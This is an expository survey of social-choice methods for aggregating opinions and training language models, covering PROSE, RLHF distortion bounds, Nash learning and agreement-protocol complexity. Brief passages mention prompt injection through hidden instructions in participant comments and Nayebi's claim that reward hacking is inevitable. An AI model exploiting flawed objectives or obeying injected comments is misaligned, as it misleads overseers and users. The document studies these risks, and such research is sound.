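A 2025 follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, also titled *Generative Social Choice*, drops the assumption that the model answers perfectly. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a larger group gets more words. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes more mistakes.

Suppose people rate statements from 1 to 6, and the model's predictions can be wrong by 1 point. The statements it writes may also be 1 point worse than the best ones, attract only 80% as many supporters, and be compared only with statements up to 80% of the permitted length. A group must then be about 1.6 times as large as before for the guarantee to apply. If everyone in such a group would rate the same statement 5, the guarantee ensures only that at least one of them rates the statement assigned to her 2 or higher. Boehmer and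 colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss in ratings when the model's answers are this inaccurate, and that the increase in group size is close to the smallest possible when the list of statements is long.

Their system, PROSE, needs only a piece of text from each person. They tested it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words, and on comments by 41 people from a Polis consultation on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. The table compares it with a single GPT-4o prompt that contains all the opinions. Scores are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. A violation is a sampled statement that would have served a large enough group better.

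| Opinions | Score, PROSE | Score, one prompt | Violations, PROSE | Violations, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, only extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE did better in all four tests, but no human rated any of its statements. GPT-4o also produced the scores, using a different and more expensive prompt, and its two ways of predicting the same people's ratings agreed rather poorly. For the obesity drug, a prompt that included the topic but none of the reviews scored 3.15, and the difference from PROSE's score was not quite statistically significant.

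*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025) also provides evidence against relying on such scores. It collected opinions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 people judge summaries of those opinions. Language models' judgments of the summaries agreed only weakly with people's. The summaries could also under-represent minority views and depend on the order in which the model received the opinions.

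Boehmer and colleagues add that a participant could try to manipulate the result by hiding instructions to the model in a comment. PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per list and read up to 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words), for at most 80 people. Speed is a smaller problem for a consultation that lasts weeks, but *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), which aims to produce a representative range of views for each new question, concludes that generative social choice does not scale to that use.

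### One statement for everyone

When a group needs a single statement, it can't give each minority its own. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. The statements come from a language model that can produce endless statements on a topic. A group with 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the model's output to it. The paper adds a small tolerance, ε, to the 70%, because with infinitely many possible statements, every one might otherwise be blocked by some group.

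Their procedure draws a random batch of statements and asks randomly chosen people, in turn, to strike out the statement they like least. The last statement left wins. The number of statements and the number of people both grow like 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, and don't depend on population size. Chooi and colleagues prove that both numbers must grow at least as fast as order 1/ε² in any procedure.

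For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 statements and the same number of people. The first person would have to find her least favourite among all 10,800 statements. Each pairwise comparison would be easy, but the group would have to make about 58 million of them.

In simulations, 20 statements and 20 people were enough. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 fictional Americans, each of whom wrote a statement and ranked all 100. A similar veto method that used 20 randomly chosen people and 20 of the statements needed an average tolerance of at most 0.0014 on each of six topics. A language model that read the same 20 statements and wrote its own compromise needed between 0.006 and 0.024, which is still low.

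The model did much worse when all the fictional voters were conservatives. On abortion, its compromise needed a tolerance of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for a statement picked at random and 0.001 for the veto method. Giving the model descriptions of the 20 voters reduced its figure to 0.11. Chooi and colleagues had expected this weakness, because developers train models to suit the general population. A language model also played the voters, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be among real conservatives.

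## Training AI on one or two comparisons per person, 2023–2026

Companies that train language models usually ask even less of each person than Polis does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, someone reads a prompt with two possible answers and picks the better one. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) notes that the datasets typically don't record who made which comparison, so each person may contribute only about one bit. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by the same kind of vote, gets little more from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

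### One reward function for everybody

RLHF has two steps. First, a program uses the comparisons to fit a reward function, which gives each possible answer a score. The program then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, without moving too far from its original behaviour.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for choices that are partly random. If someone values answer A at u(A) and answer B at u(B), both between 0 and 1, she chooses A with probability

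1/(1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The parameter β describes how reliably her choices follow her values. With β = 5, she chooses A 99.3% of the time if it is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0. If A is worth only 0.1 more than B, she chooses it 62% of the time. When β is close to 0, she chooses each option about half the time, whatever their values.

RLHF fits this formula as if all the comparisons came from one person, whom Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, A's score is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B's. The fit is the same whether everyone slightly prefers A, or 70% strongly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B.

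With three or more answers, there may be no scores that fit every pair exactly, so the fitted scores may be a compromise. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that if the opponents come from the same random mixture for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers by the share of comparisons they win, which is the Borda count. An and Du (2026) add in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers end up with this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

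### Why more people don't help

Gölz and colleagues asked how good the result is for people on average. In their model, there are m possible answers to a prompt, and a different random person makes each comparison. They proved that when m is large, no method can guarantee a distortion (the best possible welfare divided by the welfare achieved) below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

With β = 5, this is about 2.5.

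An example with β = 5 shows why. Suppose there are 101 possible answers. For 19.9% of people, answer A is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For the remaining 80.1%, A is worth 0 and each of the other 100 answers is worth 0.1. On average, A is worth 0.199 and every other answer is worth 0.080.

When people compare A with another answer, A's supporters choose it 99.3% of the time and everyone else chooses it 38% of the time, so A wins exactly half of its comparisons overall. Any two of the other answers also split people evenly, because nobody cares which of them wins. Every comparison would therefore be 50–50 whichever of the 101 answers was A, so the developer can only guess which one it is and will almost always choose an answer worth 0.080.

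A larger sample would only confirm that every pair is tied, so it would not reduce the error. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that the same limit holds for any number of people, even when later questions are chosen based on earlier answers.

The loss comes from the curve of the Bradley–Terry formula. A difference of 0.1 in value moves the chance of choosing A 12 percentage points away from 50%. A difference of 1, ten times as large, moves it 49 points, only about four times as far, so strong preferences count for too little. Caragiannis and Procaccia's random votes avoid this problem because a person's chance of voting for an alternative equals its value to her.

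Randomness in people's choices is still useful, because the frequency of "mistakes" gives some information about how much people care. The limit here therefore depends only on β, whereas even the best randomised rule has a distortion that grows like √m when people rank m alternatives without error. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time. Then β would be about 4.6 and the limit about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

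A second comparison per person could help distinguish A from the other answers. If each person compares A with two other answers, and the two choices are independent draws from the formula, 31% choose A both times, while any other answer wins both of its comparisons only 25% of the time. But this helps only if the method uses that difference. Gölz and colleagues slightly changed the electorate so that A narrowly loses to every other answer but still has the highest welfare. Most voting rules that people consider sensible do not favour an alternative that loses every pairwise vote. For all such rules, the limit stays the same however many comparisons each person makes.

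### RLHF and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, uses the same comparisons without fitting scores. It searches for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats. When people compare a random answer from this lottery with a random answer from any other, they choose the one from this lottery at least half the time. Such a lottery always exists, even when majorities form a cycle, because it is an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric game between two players.

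A short proof shows that this method achieves the best possible guarantee. With β = 5, someone who values A at u and B at v chooses A with a probability of at most

1/2 + 1.25u − 0.493v.

This expression is linear, so it also holds for averages over people and over a lottery's answers. The Nash lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best answer. So 1.25 times the lottery's welfare is at least 0.493 times the best answer's welfare, and D is at most 1.25/0.493, or about 2.53.

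RLHF with no restriction on how far the model may move picks the Borda winner. The proof for Borda has to use an inequality of this kind twice, so its guarantee is the square of the limit.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | D guaranteed by Nash learning, the best possible | D guaranteed by RLHF, without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
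| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because Gölz and colleagues prove only that RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is twice that of Nash learning. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward function, gives the same results as RLHF in their model.

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which heavily penalises a model for often giving an answer that the original model almost never gave. Nash learning's guarantee still holds relative to the best model under the same limit, while RLHF can do much worse.

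Suppose β is 5 and there are three answers, A, B and C. For 2.5% of people, B is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. For the other 97.5%, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. The original model gives A and B equally often but almost never gives C, so the choice in training is effectively between A and B. The average value is 0.195 for A and 0.025 for B, and people who compare the two choose A 71% of the time.

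But suppose nearly all the comparisons in the training data involve C. A wins 3.0% of its comparisons with C, while B wins 3.1% because of its few enthusiasts. RLHF therefore gives B the higher score and trains the model towards it, which reduces welfare by a factor of almost eight. In a similar example with β = 10, A is worth 0.1 to nearly everyone, only two people in 10,000 want B, and welfare falls by a factor of about 500. In general, the loss can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning avoids it in this example because it uses A's win rate against B.

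*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, responds to this result. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The response shows that the exponential loss arises because the answers in the comparisons differ from those the original model tends to give, not because of a basic flaw in RLHF. For instance, C appears in almost every comparison, but the model almost never produces it.

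Oko and colleagues study a version of RLHF that caps the fitted scores. They measure the mismatch between the comparisons and the original model's output by B, a bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequencies in the two. If these frequencies never differ by more than a factor of 1,000, B is about 6.9. For a representative range of restrictions on the model, D grows only like βB, apart from logarithmic factors. If there is no mismatch, D is of order β, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible.

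Gölz and colleagues had not settled the case without a mismatch. The reply suggests that the choice between RLHF and Nash learning matters less than the choice of comparisons. Developers can largely control the comparisons by showing people answers drawn from the model they are about to train. The limit of roughly β/2 still applies to every method.

Leaderboards have less control over the mismatch. Chatbot Arena fits the same formula to its votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that the resulting ranking can depend heavily on which pairs users see. For some ways of choosing pairs, they found no limit on how much better another model could be for the average user than the top-ranked one.

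### One comparison is enough if preferences are directions

Ge and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest welfare. They assume that preferences have a simple structure. A language model can represent any text as an embedding, a list of d numbers that describe its features. In their model, each person has a weight for every feature, and an answer's value to her is the sum of its features, weighted by her weights.

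Suppose the only features are length and humour. A person's weights form an arrow on a map, where east means she likes long answers and north means she likes funny ones. Ge and colleagues assume everyone's arrow has length 1. A comparison between two answers also has a direction, from the second answer to the first, and she chooses the first if this direction is within 90 degrees of her arrow.

Now suppose the centre asks each person about one random direction. The directions for which a person would choose the first answer form a half-circle centred on her arrow. If the centre keeps these directions and replaces all others with zero, the average points along her arrow and has length 1/π. The centre can therefore estimate the average arrow by averaging the results for everyone and multiplying by π. One answer gives very little information about any one person, but the errors cancel out across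 people, and it doesn't matter who gave which answer.

The average arrow is enough to calculate the average value of any answer, even one that nobody has compared. With d features, the number of people needed for an error of ε grows like d/ε². For 4,000 features, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.2 million people, ignoring constants. The estimate does not need to get the average arrow's length right. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that when values are linear in this way, two average arrows with the same direction lead RLHF to the same range of trained models, even if their lengths differ.

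### Two electorates that give the same answers

The Sign Estimator uses a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 to defend average welfare as a goal. The theorem assumes that each person, and society as a whole, makes consistent choices under risk. If society also treats people alike and is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone in it is, it must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. But a developer may also want to know whether an answer pleases everyone a little or delights half of the users and annoys the rest. A pair of electorates adapted from Ge and colleagues shows that one comparison per person can't reveal this.

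The x-axis represents length and the y-axis represents humour. In the first electorate, people care only about length. Half are at +x and want long answers, and half are at −x and want short ones. In the second, people care only about humour. Half are at +y and want funny answers, and half are at −y and want serious ones. People toss a coin to choose between two answers that differ only in a feature they don't care about.

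Any single question splits each electorate evenly, because for everyone who chooses one answer there is someone with opposite tastes who chooses the other. The centre therefore can't tell the two electorates apart by asking each person one question, even if it asks a billion people. It needs to ask the same person two diagonal questions.

| Share of people who | Half at +x, half at −x | Half at +y, half at −y |
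|---|---|---|
| choose long and funny over short and serious | 50% | 50% |
| choose long and serious over short and funny | 50% | 50% |
| choose the long answer both times or neither time | 100% | 0% |

The average arrow is zero in both electorates, so every answer has an average value of zero. But a long answer of neutral humour is worth +1 to half of the first electorate and −1 to the other half, and 0 to everyone in the second. A funny answer of medium length is worth 0 to everyone in the first electorate, and +1 to half of the second and −1 to the other half. Ge and colleagues consider a measure of welfare that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. By this measure, the centre should prefer the funny answer in the first electorate and the long one in the second.

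Two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences, not just its spread. Reversing someone's weights reverses all her choices, so one comparison per person can reveal the average of anything that changes sign when the weights are reversed, such as the weight on length, but not of something that keeps its sign, such as the square of that weight. But the square is a product of two quantities that change sign, and two choices by the same person can supply one factor each. Sums of such products cover everything else the centre might want to know.

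Estimating finer details can require many more people, though. In the proven bound for estimating averages of fourth powers of the weights, the number of people grows like d² if each person makes four comparisons, but like d¹⁴ if each makes only two. Estimating the spread is easier. Two comparisons per person are enough, with a number of people that grows only slightly faster than d. But in the guarantee for welfare adjusted for spread, halving the error takes 16 times as many people, compared with four times for average welfare.

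A graded question can replace the second comparison. Suppose the centre asks, "Do you strongly prefer the long answer to the short one?" Half of the first electorate will say yes, and nobody in the second will. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded question per person identifies the whole distribution for almost any definition of "strongly". They don't say how many people this takes, because some definitions make part of the distribution impossible to identify, and definitions close to those may need enormous samples. Many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak, so developers could use this information without asking people anything new.

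### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference comes from which questions the centre is allowed to ask. It does not come from random errors, because Ge and colleagues show that their results also hold for Bradley–Terry choices.

The electorate with 101 answers fits both models if each answer has its own feature. A's supporters have a weight of 1 on A's feature, and everyone else has a weight of 0.1 on each of the other 100 features. Both groups' arrows have length 1, since 100 × 0.1² = 1 for the second group. Comparisons among the original 101 answers are all still tied.

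In the model of Ge and colleagues, the centre can also ask about new answers that mix the features. Suppose it mixes 100 of the 101 features in equal amounts, 0.1 of each, and asks people to compare the mixture with an answer that has none of them. The mixture is chosen by 89.5% of people if it leaves out A's feature and by 91.9% if it leaves out any other. With enough people, the centre will find A even if a different person answers each question. Gölz and colleagues allow only comparisons among the 101 answers themselves, and asking these in a different order cannot make up for the lack of comparisons with mixtures.

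The assumption that all arrows have length 1 also matters, because if people choose without error, someone who cared ten times as much about every feature would still make the same choices. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same overall stake, much as earlier research on distortion assumed that each person's values add up to 1.

A developer probably couldn't ask all the questions this method requires. They would need pairs of answers that differ in any chosen direction and, for graded questions, by an exact amount. Ge and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what is possible and leave writing such answers as an engineering problem. Preferences also may not be linear. A linear model can't represent someone who likes medium-length answers best unless the embedding includes a separate feature for medium length. A developer who can only compare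 a fixed set of answers, and doesn't want to assume that preferences are linear, still faces the limit found by Gölz and colleagues.

### Asking the same person again

Aiyer and Shao kept the fixed set of alternatives and asked how many times the same person would have to repeat a comparison in order to rank language models by average value to users. For each random user and task, the centre chooses two models and asks the user to compare them up to t times. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β, and each repeat is an independent draw.

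Estimating each user's values from her choices and then averaging the estimates works badly because the values must lie between 0 and 1. If the true difference between two models is 1, the estimate can be too low but never too high, so the errors don't cancel out. With this method, the number of repeats needed to rank models whose average values differ by Δ grows like 1/Δ².

A better method starts from a surprisingly simple score. The centre keeps asking until the user changes her mind. If she chose model A s times in a row before switching to B, it records

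(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s)/β.

If she started with B, the score is the same amount with a minus sign. On average, this score exactly equals the difference between the two models' values to her. With β = 5, a run of three choices gives a score of 0.37. In the electorate with 101 answers, the score for A against any other answer averages 1 among A's supporters and −0.1 among everyone else. The overall average is about 0.12 in A's favour, although the two answers tie when each person is asked only once.

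However, some people would almost never change their minds. A supporter of A would have to answer about 150 times on average. Aiyer and Shao therefore stop asking at random, usually early, and give more weight to the later choices they do collect. They also cap the number of repeats, which introduces a small error that shrinks exponentially as the cap rises. The cap needed grows only like log(1/Δ), and the average number of comparisons per user and task stays constant as Δ shrinks. In their experiments with artificial data, that average was between 1 and 2.24.

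No method works if the maximum grows more slowly. With t repeats, the centre learns only the averages of the first t powers of people's choice probabilities. Aiyer and Shao construct pairs of electorates that have the same averages but rank the two models in opposite orders.

The constants depend strongly on β. By Aiyer and Shao's formula for the error, at most 12 repeats are needed for models that differ by 0.1 if β is 1, but the number rises to about 380 if β is 5. Few people would compare the same two answers 380 times, and those who did would probably remember their earlier choices. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a person's answers to a repeated question can be perfectly correlated, in which case repeats add no information.

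### What disagreement means

Two answers can tie because everyone is unsure, because people are firmly divided, or because nobody sees a difference but everyone has to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a developer should respond differently in each case. If people are unsure, it makes sense to average out the noise. If they are divided, the model could give different people different answers. If the question forces a choice that people don't want to make, the developer should ask a better question.

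Anonymous choices between two answers can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, so two different people disagree 42% of the time. The disagreement is all noise if each person also contradicts herself 42% of the time when asked again, and all lasting if no one ever does. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 42 percentage points when the centre knows only the 70–30 split. Unlike Aiyer and Shao, they don't need a formula for how choices depend on values.

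The centre must let people abstain to find out how many have no clear preference, and must ask repeated questions to find out whether the remaining disagreement will last. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues showed in 2025 that choices between two options generally can't identify hidden differences among people without richer feedback.

Measuring abstentions takes much less data than measuring lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues' rule sorts a question into one of the three cases by comparing both quantities with thresholds. If both are at least 0.1 from their thresholds, sorting one question correctly with 95% confidence takes about 960 people who are allowed to abstain, 15,000 who answer twice and 61,000 who answer once. These numbers are enough to guarantee that confidence, but fewer people may suffice. The method was tested only on artificial data that matched its assumptions,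 including that people who would rather abstain pick either option with equal probability when forced to choose.

### Different answers for different people

When people are divided, no single answer can satisfy everyone. Suppose half of the users want a long answer and half want a short one, and each user values the answer they want at 1 and the other at 0. Any lottery over the two answers has an average welfare of 1/2. A model that knows which group a user belongs to can achieve 1, even if the training data contain only one comparison per person.

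Chatbots often know something about their users from saved settings or earlier conversations. Brodkey and colleagues use this information to give each of several groups its own guarantee. If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could simply apply Nash learning to each one separately. But a user may be a teacher, a beginner and a Spanish speaker at the same time, and she can receive only one answer. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few people to learn from.

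Their method keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after her one comparison. As the number of comparisons grows, the distortion within every group approaches the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

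The number of people needed rises only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is large when a group is small. For example, with four answers and ten groups, a million comparisons are not enough for the theorem to rule out a fixed lottery that beats the model's answers by about 58% to 42% within a group containing a tenth of the population.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But if the information a chatbot has about its users is unrelated to their preferences, sorting them into groups can't improve on the limit for a single comparison.

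## How much exchange people and AI systems need to reach agreement, 2005–2026

Some researchers who study AI alignment (making AI systems act as people want) count the messages that people and AI systems must exchange before they all have nearly the same estimate of how good something is. Developers can train a model on people's comparisons of answers without this agreement, whether among the people or between them and the model. The bounds for choosing an outcome in auctions and elections don't determine how many messages agreement requires, because a group can choose well while its members' estimates stay far apart.

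### Two people with the same prior

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start with the same prior, meaning they agree on the probability of every possible state of the world, and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal.

The theorem doesn't say how long they would have to talk first. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that the conversation might be absurdly long, and proved the opposite. Suppose Alice and Bob want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability that sea levels will rise by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. Alice announces her estimate, Bob updates his and announces it, Alice updates hers, and so on. After at most

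1/(δε²)

messages, their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 1/4, that is 64 messages. The number of possible states does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether they know ten relevant facts or ten billion.

The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all possible states, which rises as people learn more. Before seeing the result of a coin toss, a person puts the probability of heads at 1/2, and the square is 1/4. After seeing it, they put the probability at 0 or 1, and the square averages 1/2. When Bob hears Alice's estimate, his new one draws on everything that went into hers as well as his own knowledge. The average square of his estimate exceeds hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. As long as their estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message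 raises the average square by more than δε². That average can't exceed 1, so after 1/(δε²) messages the probability that they differ by more than ε is below δ.

Aaronson shows that Alice and Bob can send "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact estimates. Each word compares the sender's estimate with what an eavesdropper with no private information would estimate from the conversation so far. The number of messages grows at the same rate, but the proven bound is 3,072 times larger, so a bound of 64 messages becomes about 197,000.

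Aaronson's lower bound for all protocols is much smaller, of order log(1/ε) bits. If Alice and Bob each hold a random number between 0 and 1 and want to agree on the average to within 0.001 with 90% probability, each must send at least 8 bits. Aaronson also constructs a case where announcing estimates in turn takes almost 1/ε² messages, although two short messages would be enough.

The common prior makes these conversations very unlike real ones. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to be 90% on average after he hears hers, but few people enter an argument expecting this.

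Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Segal's coin-toss example, the two traders agree on 1/2 from the start, although the security is worth either 0 or 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the agreed estimate is also roughly correct.

### Many participants, many objectives and no common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this model to groups of people and AI systems who may have different priors. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), states some of the bounds differently. An objective, such as honesty or privacy, gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. A state might be one conversation with a user, including everything the AI system did during it. Participants have different information about which state is the true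 one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Participants, both people and AI systems | 4 |
| M | Objectives | 3 |
| S | Possible states for each objective | 1,000 |
| ε | Largest permitted difference between two participants' expected scores | 0.1 |
| δ | Permitted probability of failure | 0.1 |
| ν | Distance between two participants' priors | 0.5 |

Nayebi writes N for n and D for S. ν is the sum of the absolute differences between two participants' probabilities for each state. If Alice gives two states probabilities of 70% and 30%, and Bob gives them 50% each, ν is 0.4. The group has reached agreement when, for every objective, any two participants' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

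| Bound | Growth | Example, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, any protocol | Mn² log(1/ε) bits | 160 bits |
| Lower, a restricted class of protocols | Mn²(Sν + log(1/ε)) bits | 24,000 bits |
| Upper | Mn²S + M³n⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | 4.4 billion messages |

The upper bound comes from a procedure that handles the objectives one at a time, in two stages. In the first stage, participants exchange estimates until their beliefs are consistent with some common prior. In the worst case, they pass messages around a ring, and it takes about n messages for a participant to learn to distinguish two states it previously could not. Each of the n participants can do this at most S − 1 times, which gives the n²S in the first term.

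They then continue as in Aaronson's protocol. For n participants on a ring, the number of messages grows like n³. All pairs must agree at once, so the procedure divides the permitted failure probability δ by n². Nayebi's formula divides by the square of that probability, which adds a factor of n⁴, for a total of n⁷. Dividing δ among M objectives adds a factor of M² in the same way, and going through the objectives one by one adds another factor of M.

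Some of this growth looks avoidable. Aaronson's bound for n people has δ where Nayebi's has δ². With Aaronson's version, the second term would be M²n⁵/(δε²), or about 9 million messages in the example instead of 4.4 billion.

Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched, up to polynomial terms in M, n, ε and δ. In the example, those terms make up nearly the whole upper bound, and the part that depends on the number of states would be as large only at about 92 million states.

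The dependence on S comes from dropping the common prior, since two priors can differ on all S states. But Nayebi's proof that this dependence is unavoidable covers only protocols that first construct a common prior in a prescribed way, and in which no single bit changes the likelihood of a state by more than a constant factor. The lower bound for all protocols does not contain S, so a better protocol might avoid the dependence.

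### Does the cost grow with the number of pairs?

The n² in the lower bounds comes from counting log(1/ε) bits for every pair of participants. Nayebi's proof does this for an example in which each participant holds a private number and the group estimates the sum. But one message can inform many pairs, so this method can count the same bits more than once.

Suppose 100 participants each hold a random number between 0 and 1 and want to agree on the average to within 0.001. At about 10 bits per pair, the 4,950 pairs would need about 49,000 bits. If one participant acts as coordinator, the other 99 can each send their number, rounded to 10 bits, and receive the average, also rounded to 10 bits. That takes 1,980 bits, and the total grows in proportion to n. The n² bound therefore seems to hold only if every pair must reach agreement separately, which a group with a coordinator or a shared noticeboard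 has no reason to do.

The amount of exchange needed also depends on who has to agree with whom. If one AI system serves 99 people and only its agreement with each of them matters, there are 99 relevant pairs. Two users who have never met don't need to agree on how helpful the system is.

### Participants with limited computing power

These bounds all assume that participants can calculate instantly. Nayebi also studies participants who must estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, and finds that they can need an enormous amount of time. For two participants with a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, Aaronson's bound for perfect reasoners is 8 messages. If the two must also be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners, Nayebi's formula gives a number of calculation steps about 19 trillion digits long.

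That number is an upper bound for one method of simulation, so faster agreement may be possible. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method, which Nayebi's own comparison of frameworks lists as suitable for participants with limited computing power and no common prior. The paper also shows that when the estimate is a list of d numbers and participants say only which action they would take, the number of rounds grows like 1/(εδ), however large d is.

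Nayebi proves a lower bound for sampling. If two priors differ only about a rare event, participants need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice the difference. In the hardest example, ν shrinks like e^(−S), where S is the number of states, so the number of samples grows like e^S, which is about 485 million for 20 states. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in an objective) is inevitable somewhere in a large state space, and that oversight should focus on the situations where safety matters most.

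This is good advice for anyone who tests AI systems, since random tests rarely trigger rare disasters. But the result is weaker as a limit on agreement. Before anyone has private information, two priors at distance ν give expected scores that differ by at most ν/2, so people who disagree only about a one-in-485-million event would already agree almost perfectly about an average score. Their disagreement matters if the objective depends mainly on the rare event, which Nayebi's framework allows.

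### Serving people without agreeing with them

Nayebi presents the model as a best case. If perfectly rational, honest participants need a lot of communication to agree, then real people and AI systems, who are neither, must need even more. But this follows only if the real participants are also trying to reach agreement, and much of what people want from an AI system is less demanding than that.

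Suppose Alice rates answer A at 0.9 and answer B at 0.2, while an AI system predicts that she will rate them at 0.6 and 0.5. Each prediction is off by 0.3, but the system still gives her A, the answer she prefers. Asking her to compare the two answers once would have been enough to identify A. Nayebi acknowledges that full agreement isn't always necessary and that the framework can also represent agreement on the best action.

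The model fits conflicting preferences less well, because each objective is one scoring function that applies to everybody. Participants can disagree about which state they are in, but not about how good that state is. If half of a chatbot's users want long answers and half want short ones, exchanging information will not make them want the same thing. The model could treat each user's satisfaction as a separate objective, but then every user would have to estimate every other user's satisfaction. A developer who wants high average welfare does not need users to agree or to make these estimates.

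*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user who consults several AI advisers can do well even if none of them shares her goals. Suppose she cares equally about a treatment's cost and effectiveness, while one adviser cares only about cost and another only about effectiveness. Suppose also that she would make her best choice if either adviser switched to the advice a perfectly aligned one would give. In equilibrium, neither adviser gains by switching, so each already does at least as well by its own measure as it would if she made that choice. Her measure is the average of theirs, so she does at least as well too. The argument works whenever her goals are a weighted average of the advisers' goals, but it assumes that the advisers reach an equilibrium, and it fails if she cares about something that none of them cares about.

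Participants can reach agreement and benefit little from it. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers several participants with private observations who talk before one person acts. Talking until they agree on the best action can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems with low communication complexity. The benefit of the agreed action falls exponentially as the communication complexity rises.

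### Keeping the list of objectives short

Nayebi's main practical conclusion is that nobody can align AI systems with "all human values", and that people should first agree on a small set of objectives. The paper also suggests delegating some objectives or introducing them gradually.

The lower bound grows only in proportion to M, so a long list of objectives does not by itself make agreement impractical. With 1,000 objectives, ten participants and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 664,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. Computers can exchange that in an instant, but for people it would amount to 10,000 ratings each. The bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, as in Nayebi's extreme case of a separate objective for every state. It also assumes that learning about one objective reveals nothing about the others, but objectives such as honesty and helpfulness probably overlap.

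In a follow-up paper, Nayebi proposes five objectives for a corrigible AI system, one that accepts correction and shutdown. The objectives, in strict order of priority, are to defer to people, preserve the off switch, tell the truth, avoid large side effects and do the task. No gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one.

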